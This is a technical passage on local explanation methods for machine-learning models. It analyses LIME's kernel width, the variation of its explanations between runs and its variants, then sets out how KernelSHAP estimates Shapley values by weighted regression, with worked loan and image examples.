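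The surrogate's fit isn't enough to choose the width. In the loan example, the surrogate accounts for 89% of the variance in the model's outputs at $p = 0.5$ and 98% at $p = 0.9$. A narrower neighbourhood usually makes a linear fit look better, but the attributions from the better fit here sum to 84.

### The coefficients LIME converges to

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the limit of image LIME for any model with bounded outputs, ignoring the small ridge penalty. For a very wide kernel, the coefficient of patch $j$ converges to

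$$\phi_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[v(z) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[v(z)]\bigr),$$

where the averages run over all masks with equal weight. In the loan example, the average output is 32.5 overall and 50 when income is present, so income gets 2 × 17.5 = 35. The limit is also additive at any width: if a model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of theirs. In joint work with Ulrike von Luxburg, Garreau (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, had already proved a similar convergence result for tables.

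The theorem also gives a mask count that guarantees a given accuracy, but the count is too large to use in practice. It grows with $d^7 e^{4/\sigma^2}$, and at the default width of $\sigma = 0.25$ the exponential factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. In experiments on handwritten digits, 1,000 masks were enough to bring the coefficients close to their predicted limits.

Garreau and Mardaoui checked whether the limits make sense by applying the theory to models simple enough to have an obvious right answer. One was a shape detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one patch and removed patches turn black, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape extends over $q$ patches, each of them gets about $1/2^{q-1}$ with a wide kernel, so the first patch's coefficient halves even if only a few of the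 shape's pixels fall in a second patch.

This division looks fair for two patches, but with ten, each patch gets 0.002, for a total of 0.02. Yet removing any one of them would change the output from 1 to 0. LIME's values are this small because a random mask hardly ever keeps all ten patches, so the detector almost never switches on in the samples. The Shapley value would give each patch 0.1. A user who divides an image into finer patches for a more precise explanation could therefore get one in which no patch seems to matter.

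A patch that the model uses can also get exactly zero. For a linear model with weight $w_u$ on pixel $u$, the coefficient of patch $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{u \in \text{patch } j} w_u\,(x_u - r_u),$$

where $x_u$ is the pixel's value and $r_u$ its replacement. It doesn't depend on the kernel width, since a linear model has no interactions. But it is zero whenever the replacement equals the original. Garreau and Mardaoui demonstrated this with a linear model that had large weights in one corner of a digit image. The corner was already black, so replacing it with black changed nothing and its coefficient was zero.

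The default replacement, each patch's mean colour, can similarly cause LIME to miss patches that the model uses. If a model outputs the average brightness of a photograph, filling a patch with its own mean leaves the output unchanged. LIME therefore gives every patch a weight of zero, although the model uses all of them. Using more masks or a different kernel width would not change this.

A coefficient can also be zero because a feature's effects cancel. At $p = 0.5$, "bad" in the sentiment example gets a coefficient of zero because it lowers the score in half the masks and raises it by the same amount in the other half. The word's Shapley value is also zero, so this problem isn't specific to LIME.

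### Surrogates that can bend

These results all depend on the surrogate being linear in the mask. If the surrogate also had a term for $z_1z_2$, it would recover the loan model's 10, 20, 10 and 30 exactly at any $p$ between 0 and 1, and the kernel width would no longer affect the answer. The user would then see the 30-point interaction separately instead of mixed into two other numbers.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 15 versions of LIME, including its own, and ten of them still use some form of linear surrogate.

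Shrestha and colleagues replaced LIME's linear model with multivariate adaptive regression splines. Such a spline is a sum of hinge functions, such as $\max(0, x_1 - t)$, which is zero up to the threshold $t$ and then rises in a straight line. Products of hinges represent interactions. Their method also draws points directly from a ball around the explained input, with more of them where the kernel is larger, whereas LIME draws from the whole feature space and gives distant points less weight.

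Tests on five tabular data sets, with three types of model and six kernel widths, measured how far the surrogate's predicted probabilities were from the model's at 50,000 new points in the neighbourhood. The method's average error was 65% lower than LIME's. Most of that gain came from the sampling. LEMON, a 2023 method that samples from the same kind of ball but fits a linear surrogate, already had an error 47% lower than LIME's. The splines reduced the remaining error by 32%.

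The comparison with LEMON is also fairer, because the test points came from the distribution on which both methods trained their surrogates. On one data set, LIME's error reached 0.85, while a surrogate that always returned 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5.

How much the splines help depends on the model and the width. These are the errors on the Wine data set, where the default width is 2.7:

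| Kernel width | Random forest, linear | Random forest, splines | Neural network, linear | Neural network, splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.030 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 2.7 | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.273 | 0.202 |

In a small enough neighbourhood, the neural network is nearly linear and the splines bring no benefit. A random forest's output changes in steps, which don't flatten out as the neighbourhood shrinks, so the splines remain more accurate at every width. At the default width, the splines still miss the neural network's probabilities by 0.2, which is a large error for a model meant to describe local behaviour.

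Bouyahia and Kalogeratos instead fit an ordinary decision tree to the altered inputs and convert it into a small neural network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. They then soften the splits, so that an input near a threshold belongs partly to both sides, and adjust all the splits together to reduce the weighted squared loss. They report consistently better fidelity than traditional surrogates on several tabular data sets, though their method takes more computation. Even a plain tree with four leaves would fit the loan example exactly, and it would represent the interaction as a rule that the score is 70 with both income and savings.

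A tree's rule is easy to read, but a spline surrogate's terms must be converted into attributions. Shrestha and colleagues combine the coefficients of all the terms that involve a feature, and the result can depend heavily on how they combine them. For example, the line $3(x - 50)$ can be written as $3\max(0, x - 50) - 3\max(0, 50 - x)$. Its slope is 3 everywhere, but adding the two coefficients gives zero.

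## Why LIME's explanations change between runs

The limits in the previous section assume unlimited samples. In practice, LIME fits its surrogate to at most a few thousand altered inputs and draws a different set each run, so its explanations can change between runs. The size of the change depends on the model, the weights, the ridge penalty and the rule for selecting features.

### What random masks leave to chance

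The coefficients vary between runs because the linear surrogate can't represent all of the model's behaviour. If the model's output were exactly linear in the mask, any set of masks that allowed the features' effects to be separated would give the same coefficients, aside from the small effect of the penalty.

In the loan example with $p = 0.5$, the best linear surrogate misses the model's output by 7.5 points on every mask, sometimes above and sometimes below. With unlimited samples these misses balance out, but in a small sample they can happen to line up with the presence of income and shift its coefficient. The standard error of the coefficient is roughly the typical miss, divided by the standard deviation of the feature's zeros and ones and by the square root of the number of masks:

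$$\frac{7.5}{0.5\sqrt{m}} = \frac{15}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The standard deviation of income's coefficient between runs is 1.5 points with 100 masks and 0.47 with 1,000. With 1,000 masks, the coefficient would fall between 34 and 36 in about 19 of 20 runs. When a model has stronger interactions, LIME's linear fit has larger errors, so its coefficients vary more between runs with the same number of masks.

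For images, the features can also change. The library divides the picture into patches with a segmentation algorithm. If the user doesn't supply a seed for that algorithm, uithub's copy of the code draws one at random for each explanation, so two runs may attribute the prediction to slightly different patches. Giving the explainer a fixed seed makes a whole script reproducible, but a second call on the same explainer still uses new masks because the random number generator continues from where the first call stopped.

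### Effective sample size

The standard error above assumes that all masks count equally. When the weights differ, a few masks can dominate the fit, and the rest add almost nothing. The usual summary is the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted masks would be as informative:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the weight of mask $i$. Ten masks with equal weights give 10. One mask with a weight of 1 and nine with a weight of 0.1 give $1.9^2/1.09$, or about 3.3.

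Applied to the library's default settings, the formula gives these values:

| Input | Masks drawn | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Image with 20 patches | 1,000 | about 890 |
| Text with 100 words | 5,000 | about 3,300 |
| Table with 20 numerical columns | 5,000 | about 4,960 |

So unequal weights barely reduce the effective sample size at the defaults, and they can't be the main reason default explanations vary. They matter once someone narrows the kernel. One kernel from the previous section divides a mask's weight by nine for each removed feature. With three features and $p = 0.5$, 1,000 masks weighted this way have an effective size of about 230. With twenty features, the same kernel leaves about one effective mask for every 20,000 drawn, because almost no random mask keeps nearly all the features.

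The right width also depends on how the code measures distance. Another implementation, by DEEL, uses a default width of 45 for Euclidean distance. According to its documentation, a width that doesn't suit the input size can push all the weights close to zero.

### The penalty and the shortlist

Small weights also make the ridge penalty matter more, because it shrinks the coefficients more when the total weight of the masks is smaller. For the 20-patch image, that total is about 500, and the penalty hardly matters. If the total were 4, the penalty would halve the coefficients. If it were far below 1, the coefficients would be almost zero, and the ranking would depend on tiny differences.

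*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) argues that LIME shouldn't use the ridge penalty. Ridge regression is useful when the data are noisy and many sets of coefficients fit about equally well, but LIME's data points are the model's outputs, which contain no noise. In the paper's one-feature example, the default penalty badly distorted the slope when the kernel was narrow. The argument is weaker when there are fewer masks than features.

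Because LIME shows only a shortlist of features, small numerical differences between runs can change which features the user sees. Suppose two words compete for the last of ten places in a text explanation. Their coefficients would be 0.050 and 0.048 with unlimited masks, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.005. The weaker word takes the place in 39% of runs. Using four times as many masks reduces this to 29%, and using a hundred times as many reduces it to 0.2%. Swapping the two words also changes the coefficients of the other words on the list.

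When an explanation is short, the library adds features one by one, so picking a different feature early can change every later choice. Image explanations include every patch by default, but the library's display function highlights only the five with the largest positive coefficients, so the highlighted patches can still change between runs when coefficients are nearly equal.

Such near-ties are common when a model has many inputs. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) applied LIME to a credit-scoring model with 100 variables and got a long list of small coefficients, almost all of similar size. They attribute this to the kernel, because in many dimensions all random points lie at about the same distance from the point being explained.

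### Measuring the disagreement

The same paper proposes two stability indices, both computed from repeated runs on one prediction. The Variables Stability Index is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. Two runs that each select five features, four of them the same, score 80%. The Coefficients Stability Index uses confidence intervals to check whether different runs assign statistically equal coefficients to the same feature.

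The two indices detect different problems, since runs can select the same features with very different coefficients. However, a good score on the second index can mean only that the intervals are wide. The intervals come from a formula that assumes independent, normally distributed errors, but LIME's errors are the differences between the surrogate's predictions and the model's. These follow a pattern set by the model, and in the loan example they are always plus or minus 7.5.

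Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the variation for text. They explained the predictions of three language-model classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on three document collections, using 1,000 to 7,000 samples per explanation, and compared each explanation with one that used the default of 5,000.

| Data set | Mean similarity to the default explanation | Lowest similarity |
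|---|---|---|
| GB | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| S2D | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB | 71.5% | 67.3% |

Similarity was lower for longer documents, which have more words to estimate and more words with nearly equal weights. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, explanations built from fewer than 4,000 samples changed a lot when the number of samples changed even slightly. Above 4,000, adding more samples helped less and less. Burger and colleagues point out that an earlier study of LIME's robustness overstated the method's instability because it used only 500 samples.

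These percentages don't isolate the effect of a smaller budget, partly because some of the budgets were larger than the default. The explanation at the default budget also varies randomly between runs. If errors shrink with the square root of the budget, the coefficients from two runs at the default of 5,000 samples should differ by about 58% as much as those from one run at 1,000 and one at 5,000. A good part of the shortfall from 100% would therefore remain even if every run used the default. The study left the source of the instability for future work.

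### GLIME's test on ImageNet

For images, the best-known diagnosis is in *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023). They picked one photograph from each of 100 random classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and explained the predictions of two image classifiers. They repeated each explanation with ten random seeds, keeping the division into patches fixed. To compare two runs, they listed the 20 top-ranked patches from each and divided the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one.

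With a kernel width of 0.25, two LIME runs shared only about 11 of their top 20 patches, an overlap of about 0.4, even with over 2,000 samples. Tan and colleagues traced this to the sample weights, which were so small that the penalty dominated the fit and pushed the coefficients towards zero.

Their remedy moves the weights into the sampling. Instead of drawing masks evenly and giving most of them a negligible weight, GLIME-Binomial, one of several versions they propose, draws masks in proportion to their weight and then counts them all equally. For their kernel, this amounts to keeping each patch independently with probability

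$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

They report that GLIME gives stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples.

The principle is sound. With twenty features and the kernel that divides the weight by nine for each feature removed, 1,000 masks drawn directly at $p = 0.9$ are about as informative as 20 million drawn at $p = 0.5$ and weighted afterwards. However, the experiment doesn't test LIME as most people run it. Tan and colleagues correctly call 0.25 the default width, but the library uses it with cosine distance. According to GLIME's appendix, the experiments used L2 (Euclidean) distance. The original LIME paper suggests that distance for images.

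| For an image with 20 patches | Library default | GLIME's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Distance with half the patches removed | 0.29 | 3.2 |
| Weight with half the patches removed | 0.50 | $3 \times 10^{-70}$ |
| Weight with one patch removed | 0.99 | $10^{-7}$ |
| Effective sample size of 1,000 masks | about 890 | 1 |

If the experiments kept the library's halved exponent, the half-masked image would have a weight of about $10^{-35}$ instead, which makes no practical difference.

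These weights explain why LIME did so badly in the test. The library always includes the unaltered image as a sample, with a weight of 1. Of 1,000 random masks over 20 patches, the one closest to the original typically removes three or four patches, and its weight is at most about $10^{-21}$. The next closest masks often have weights millions of times smaller than that. With the penalty at full strength, the ranking then depends mostly on which patches the closest masks happen to remove, and those patches are different in every run.

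GLIME-Binomial has the opposite problem at this width. It removes a given patch with a probability of about $10^{-7}$, or once in 8.9 million samples. With 20 patches and 400 samples, fewer than one explanation in 1,000 would include any altered image. In the rest, the model would return the same output for all 400 samples, so every patch would get the same coefficient. Any fixed rule for breaking ties would then produce the same top 20 for every seed, and the explanations would agree perfectly even though they contained no information about which patches matter.

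Results in the paper's appendix for four kernel widths are consistent with this explanation. The second column comes from the formula, and the last two columns show the overlaps measured for GLIME-Binomial.

| Kernel width | Chance of removing a patch | Overlap, 128 samples | Overlap, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.533 | 0.725 |
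| 5 | 0.49 | 0.493 | 0.661 |

The overlap is almost perfect when the formula hardly alters the image, but falls sharply when it alters the image more. At a width of 0.5, 256 samples give an overlap of 0.688. The claim that 200 to 400 samples are enough for GLIME-Binomial therefore holds only at the width where the image hardly changes, which is where the claim is least informative.

At a width of 0.25, $p$ is so high that GLIME-Binomial's coefficients converge to the drop in the output when each patch is removed on its own. For 20 patches, 21 model evaluations give those drops exactly, without random sampling.

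The paper's claim of exponentially faster convergence is based on a comparison of two theoretical guarantees. Each gives a number of samples that is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. The guarantee for GLIME-Binomial still grows with $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, the factor that made the earlier guarantee for image LIME useless in practice.

GLIME-Gauss, another version in the paper, is stable for a different reason. It adds random noise to the image instead of removing patches. With 256 samples, its overlap was between 0.88 and 0.90 at all four widths. But it measures how the model reacts to small disturbances, which can differ from how it reacts when part of the picture is missing. In a trial, ten participants rated GLIME's explanations above LIME's, averaging 3.37 against 2.96 out of 5 when the classifier was right and 3.42 against 2.33 when it was wrong. The ratings show which explanations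 people found more convincing or helpful, but a convincing explanation may not match the model.

The last row of the table is the most useful for judging ordinary LIME because, at a width of 5, GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch with a probability of about one half and weights all masks equally, which is close to the library's default. An overlap of 0.661 means two runs with about 1,000 masks share roughly 16 of their top 20 patches. Default image explanations therefore vary, but much less than the figure of 0.4 suggests, and many of the swaps probably involve patches with little effect. The agreement of 0.89 that Lindl and colleagues measured for LIME in 2026, on a different scale, also points to moderate variation.

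### What other remedies give up

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan introduced in 2019, eliminates the random draw, so every run gives the same result. It groups the training data by hierarchical clustering, uses nearest neighbours to find the explained row's cluster, and fits the linear surrogate to the rows in that cluster. However, the method needs the training data and can't create more points where there are too few. Visani and colleagues warn that the surrogate may approximate the model badly in these sparse regions. An unusual applicant, who may most need an explanation, is likely to be in such a region, and repeated runs would not reveal the error.

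OptiLIME keeps the random samples and tunes the kernel width. A wide kernel gives stable coefficients but a poor fit, and a narrow one does the reverse. The user chooses a target for $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for, and the method searches for the widest kernel that still reaches it. If $\tilde R^2$ is the target, the search maximises

$$\begin{cases} R^2 & \text{if } R^2 \le \tilde R^2 \\ 2\tilde R^2 - R^2 & \text{if } R^2 > \tilde R^2 \end{cases}$$

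so that overshooting the target counts as much against a width as falling short of it.

Visani and colleagues tried this with a target of 0.9 on a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 features. The search produced a somewhat wider kernel for a 65-year-old than for a 49-year-old. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the older person and 0.79 for the younger. Part of that difference could come from the different kernel widths.

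The choice of target also affects the answer. In the loan example, income gets about 36 points in the widest neighbourhood that reaches an $R^2$ of 0.90, and about 43 in the widest that reaches 0.95. The method doesn't indicate which target is right, and ELI5's documentation warns that a high score may only mean that the neighbourhood is too small to be interesting. The search also requires many model evaluations. The one-feature demonstration tried 60 widths, which would take 300,000 model evaluations at 5,000 samples each.

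A third approach chooses the samples deliberately. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) applies optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing the measurements that determine a model's coefficients most precisely. Points very close to the explained input help little in estimating the local slope because they barely differ from the input, and distant points have almost no weight. With one feature, the best design puts two points at equal distances on either side of the input. Repeating a measurement would return the same output, so the method fills the rest of the budget with slightly shifted copies of those points and adds the input itself.

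They tested this on a smooth curve with one feature, explaining 11 points with 10 samples each. Over 100 runs, the designed samples gave more accurate surrogates on average than LIME's random ones at almost every point. The test doesn't show how much the method saves with twenty or a hundred features. The design also places its samples at a few locations and assumes that the model is close to linear between them, so it can miss a bend that random samples would reveal.

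Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the results depends heavily on choosing a sensible width. They found theirs with OptiLIME's procedure, which requires repeated runs. Doing this for every prediction would cancel out the computation saved. Other methods, such as S-LIME and BayesLIME, keep the sampling random and estimate the remaining error to decide how many samples to draw.

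*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025; accepted for KDD 2026) samples near the model's decision boundary instead of evenly around the input. It starts from slightly noisy copies of the input. For each copy, it searches for the smallest change that flips the model's decision, and then for the smallest change that flips it back. The two resulting points lie just on either side of the boundary. The explanation is a logistic regression fitted to many such pairs.

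In a comparison with LIME, GLIME and two other variants on six tabular data sets and three types of neural network, ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations. It was the most stable in 12 and tied with the best competitor in 4. The comparison included four versions of ABLE, which gave it more chances to come first than any single rival.

The pairs make the surrogate more consistent because they all lie near the same part of the boundary, whereas random samples around a clear-cut case may all receive the same decision. But the explanation then describes the boundary instead of the area around the input. If the bank rejected an applicant by a wide margin, the explanation shows which features separate approval from rejection among borderline applicants, and those may not be the features that made this applicant's score so low. Some of the searches also need the model's gradients,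 which users who can only run the model don't have.

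## How KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression

Unlike LIME's target, Shapley values don't depend on a kernel width. The value function $v$ determines one correct attribution for each feature, and the remaining problem is to estimate these attributions from far fewer than $2^d$ subsets. KernelSHAP does this with a linear regression on masks like LIME's, but with different weights and two constraints. Permutation sampling, an older method, needs no regression and is useful for comparison.

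### Averaging over random orders

Permutation sampling averages each feature's marginal contributions over a random sample of feature orders instead of all of them. Castro, Gómez and Tejada described it for general cooperative games in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009).

In the loan example, income gets either 20 or 50 points depending on the order, and the standard deviation is 15 for a single order and $15/\sqrt{n}$ for the average of $n$ orders. The same holds for savings, which get either 10 or 40 points. Age gets zero in every order.

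In general, the mean squared error per feature is the average variance of the features' marginal contributions, divided by the number of orders (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025, *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*). In the example, that is $(225 + 225 + 0)/3$ divided by $n$, or $150/n$.

The error in each attribution doesn't determine how often the ranking is right. In the example, an order that gives income 20 always gives savings 40, so the errors in the two attributions have opposite signs. With ten orders, savings ranks above income in 17% of runs. Drawing ten separate orders for each feature would lower that figure to 6% without changing the error in either attribution, but it would require more evaluations.

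The weakness of permutation sampling is that it uses each evaluation for very few features. In the order income, savings, age, the value of 70 for income and savings together contributes to the attributions of savings (70 − 30) and age (70 − 70), but not to that of income. Fumagalli and colleagues note that methods of this kind use each evaluated subset for at most two attributions. An order of $d$ features passes through $d+1$ subsets, from the empty one to the full one. All orders share the first and last, so each order requires $d-1$ new evaluations of $v$. With 20 features, 1,000 subsets are enough for 52 orders, so each attribution is an average of only 52 numbers.

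One way to use every subset for every feature is to take the average output of the subsets that contain income and subtract the average output of those that don't. Musco and Witter (2024) explain in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that this tends to work poorly because both averages vary so much. They describe KernelSHAP's regression as a more effective way to reuse subsets.

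### A regression that returns the Shapley values

The method relies on a theorem. Take all subsets except the empty and the full one, and fit a linear surrogate to their values by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{\phi_0,\dots,\phi_d}\; \sum_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|)\,\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

Require the surrogate to match $v$ exactly on the two subsets left out:

$$\phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = v(N)$$

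If the weight of a subset of size $s$ is

$$w(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)},$$

then the fitted coefficients $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$ are the Shapley values. The function $w$ is called the Shapley kernel. Lundberg and Lee proved the result in 2017 and discovered while preparing their paper that econometrics already had an equivalent formulation. Musco and Witter credit it to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues.

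For sizes 0 and $d$, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. Any mismatch on the empty or full subset would make the total loss infinite, so the surrogate must match both values exactly. In practice, software avoids infinite weights by setting $\phi_0$ to $v(\varnothing)$, expressing one of the other coefficients as the total attribution minus the rest, and fitting the remaining coefficients by ordinary regression. Because the surrogate matches both values, SHAP's attributions, unlike LIME's, always add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting level.

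The kernel also differs from LIME's in shape. These are its values for ten features:

| Subset size | Number of subsets of each size | Weight of each subset | Share of total weight, per size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 0.1 | 19.6% |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 0.0125 | 11.0% |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 0.0036 | 8.4% |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 0.0018 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 7.1% |

LIME's weights fall steadily as the mask removes more features. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a subset with one feature has the same weight as a subset with all but one. These subsets isolate the effect of adding one feature to none or removing one from the full input. Mid-sized subsets reveal less about any one feature, and there are many more of them, so each has a small weight. With 20 features, a subset of size 1 has about 49,000 times the weight of a subset of size 10.

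The loan example is small enough to check by hand. With three features, the kernel gives a weight of 1/3 to every subset of size 1 or 2, so all six count equally. The constraints set $\phi_0$ to 10 and require the three attributions to sum to 60. The subset with only income adds 20 points to the starting level, so its squared error is $(\phi_1 - 20)^2$. The subset with savings and age adds 10 points, and the surrogate predicts $\phi_2 + \phi_3$, which must equal $60 - \phi_1$. Its squared error is therefore $(\phi_1 - 50)^2$. Treating the other four subsets in the same way gives a total of

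$$(\phi_1-20)^2 + (\phi_1-50)^2 + (\phi_2-10)^2 + (\phi_2-40)^2 + 2\phi_3^2.$$

The number with the smallest total squared distance to 20 and 50 is their average, 35. For 10 and 40 it is 25, and the last term is smallest at zero. These are the Shapley values, and they sum to 60 as required. Lundberg and Lee give the same intuition for the general theorem, which is that a Shapley value is a difference of averages and least squares produces averages.

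The surrogate is still off by 15 points on each of four of the six subsets. By the theorem, though, the best-fitting coefficients under these weights and constraints are the Shapley values, even if the surrogate doesn't fit well.

### Fitting the regression to a sample

The full regression needs $v$ for every subset, so it saves nothing by itself. KernelSHAP evaluates the empty and full subsets, then draws $m$ masks $z_1,\dots,z_m$ with probabilities proportional to the kernel. Because heavily weighted subsets turn up more often, the fit can treat all the drawn masks equally. (The SHAP library refines the draw, for example by pairing each subset with its complement.)

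Covert and Lee write the solution in closed form. It depends on the sample only through two averages:

$$\hat A = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m z_j z_j^{\top}, \qquad \hat b = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m z_j\,\bigl(v(z_j)-v(\varnothing)\bigr)$$

The matrix $\hat A$ describes the masks alone. Its diagonal entries are the shares of masks that keep each feature, and the others are the shares that keep each pair of features together. The vector $\hat b$ contains the model's outputs. Its entry for income is the average gain over the starting level, with masks that remove income counted as zero. If $\Delta = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ is the total to divide and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, then

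$$\hat\phi = \hat A^{-1}\hat b + \hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1\;\frac{\Delta - \mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\hat b}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

The first term is the ordinary regression solution with the starting level fixed. The second corrects it so that the attributions sum to $\Delta$.

Suppose the sample contains each of the six subsets in the loan example equally often. Each feature then appears in half of the masks and each pair in one sixth, and $\hat b$ is (16.7, 13.3, 5). The first term gives 29 for income, 19 for savings and −6 for age, a total of 42, which is 18 points too low. The correction adds 6 to each value, which gives 35, 25 and 0.

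With few masks, the constraint can assign points to the wrong feature. If the sample contains only two subsets, income alone and savings alone, the surrogate fits both perfectly with attributions of 20 for income and 10 for savings. The constraint then assigns the remaining 30 points to age, which the model doesn't use.

### Bias and variance

An estimate can go wrong in two ways. Its average over many runs can differ from the correct value (bias), and single runs can scatter around that average (variance). Covert and Lee split the mean squared error accordingly:

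$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb E\,\|\hat\phi-\mathbb E[\hat\phi]\|^2}_{\text{variance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\|\mathbb E[\hat\phi]-\phi\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}$$

KernelSHAP's bias is hard to calculate. Both $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ are right on average, but the formula multiplies one by the inverse of the other, and the average of such a product generally isn't the product of the averages. Strictly speaking, the bias is undefined, as Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values*, because there is always some chance that the drawn masks fail to determine a unique solution. In the loan example, this happens when every mask is either the same subset or its complement. With ten masks, the probability is 1 in 19,683, so the problem has little practical importance.

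Covert and Lee built a version that is easier to analyse. The masks come from a known distribution, so the long-run average of $zz^{\top}$, which they call $A$, can be worked out exactly without running the model. Every diagonal entry is 1/2, and the other entries depend only on $d$. Their unbiased KernelSHAP uses this exact matrix and estimates only the part that involves the model's outputs. The formula then simplifies to

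$$\bar\phi_i = \frac{\Delta}{d} + \frac{2H}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \Bigl(z_{ji}-\frac{k_j}{d}\Bigr)\,v(z_j), \qquad H = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1},$$

where $z_{ji}$ is 1 if mask $j$ keeps feature $i$, and $k_j$ is the number of features that mask $j$ keeps. Every feature starts with an equal share of the total. Masks that keep the feature then count positively and masks that remove it count negatively. Because this is a plain average of independent terms, it is correct on average for any $m$, and its variance falls as $1/m$. Its typical error therefore falls as $1/\sqrt m$, the same rate as for permutation sampling.

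Covert and Lee compared the two versions by explaining one prediction from a census income data set 250 times with each and measuring the errors against a converged estimate. Most of the error in both came from variance. The original version had almost no bias and much lower variance than the other.

They repeated the comparison on 100 predictions from each of three data sets, with 100 runs per prediction and 256 masks per run:

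| Data set | Unbiased: squared bias | Unbiased: variance | Original: squared bias | Original: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0002 | 0.0208 | 0.0000 | 0.0007 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0000 | 0.0006 |
| German Credit | 0.0026 | 0.2561 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 |

Oddly, the unbiased version has the larger measured bias. Covert and Lee attribute this to estimation error, and the numbers are consistent with that explanation. An average of 100 runs still has a hundredth of the variance of one run, which is 0.2561 / 100, or about 0.0026.

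In these measurements, the original version's variance multiplied by the number of masks, $m$, also stayed roughly constant, which suggested that the variance falls as $1/m$. Covert and Lee couldn't prove this, but Mayer and Wüthrich did in 2025, with a formula for the limiting variance. In a test with four features and 1,000 runs per sample size, the formula already matched the observed scatter at 256 masks, the smallest size they tried. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for a version with a small ridge penalty. They imply that its squared bias shrinks roughly as $1/m^2$, so with enough masks the bias becomes negligible next to the variance.

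### Why the exact matrix makes the estimate worse

To reach the same accuracy as the original, the unbiased version needed about 24 times as many masks on the bank marketing data, 30 times as many on census income, 36 times as many on a breast cancer data set with 100 genes, and 1,270 times as many on German Credit. This seems strange, because the unbiased version replaces an estimated matrix with the exact one.

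This is because the original version corrects for chance imbalances in the masks it drew, while the unbiased version doesn't. Take a model that gives every applicant a score of 50, whatever their income, savings and age. All attributions should be zero. Suppose a sample of 100 masks happens to keep income 55 times, and savings and age 50 times each. The original version subtracts the starting level, which is also 50, from the model's output for each mask it drew. Every entry of $\hat b$ is then zero, however often income appears, and the regression returns zero for every feature. The unbiased version assumes that income appeared in exactly half of the masks, so the five extra appearances lead it to give income +5 and the other two features −2.5 each.

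The same thing happens when someone estimates average height by adding up the heights of the people who came to a meeting and dividing by the number expected. The result is right on average over many meetings, but each estimate varies with attendance. Dividing by the number who actually came removes that source of error.

The argument extends to every model whose output is additive in the mask. For such a model, $\hat b$ equals $\hat A$ multiplied by the correct attributions, so the sampling errors in the two cancel. Mayer and Wüthrich note that the original version is then exact once the masks determine the coefficients, while the unbiased version still has sampling error. For other models, some error remains, which Liu and colleagues analyze using additive surrogates. The Shapley values of an additive surrogate are its coefficients, so one can subtract any such surrogate from the model's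 output, estimate the Shapley values of the remainder from random masks, and add the coefficients back. A better surrogate leaves a smaller remainder with less sampling error. Unbiased KernelSHAP subtracts nothing, whereas the original version, with many masks, performs as if it had subtracted the best additive surrogate, even though that surrogate isn't known in advance.

The loan example shows how much each improvement reduces the error. The second column gives the squared error for large $m$, summed over the three features and multiplied by $m$.

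| What is subtracted from the output | Squared error × $m$ | Masks needed, relative to KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unbiased KernelSHAP) | 6,950 | 7.7 |
| The starting level of 10 | 3,950 | 4.4 |
| The starting level, and 20 points per kept feature | 1,550 | 1.7 |
| The best additive surrogate, $10 + 35z_1 + 25z_2$ (KernelSHAP) | 900 | 1 |

Adding 100 points to every output would change neither the Shapley values nor KernelSHAP's error, but the unbiased version would then need 114 times as many masks as KernelSHAP, instead of 7.7 times. The ratio was 1,270 on German Credit, probably because the outputs there were also large compared with the part an additive surrogate couldn't reproduce.

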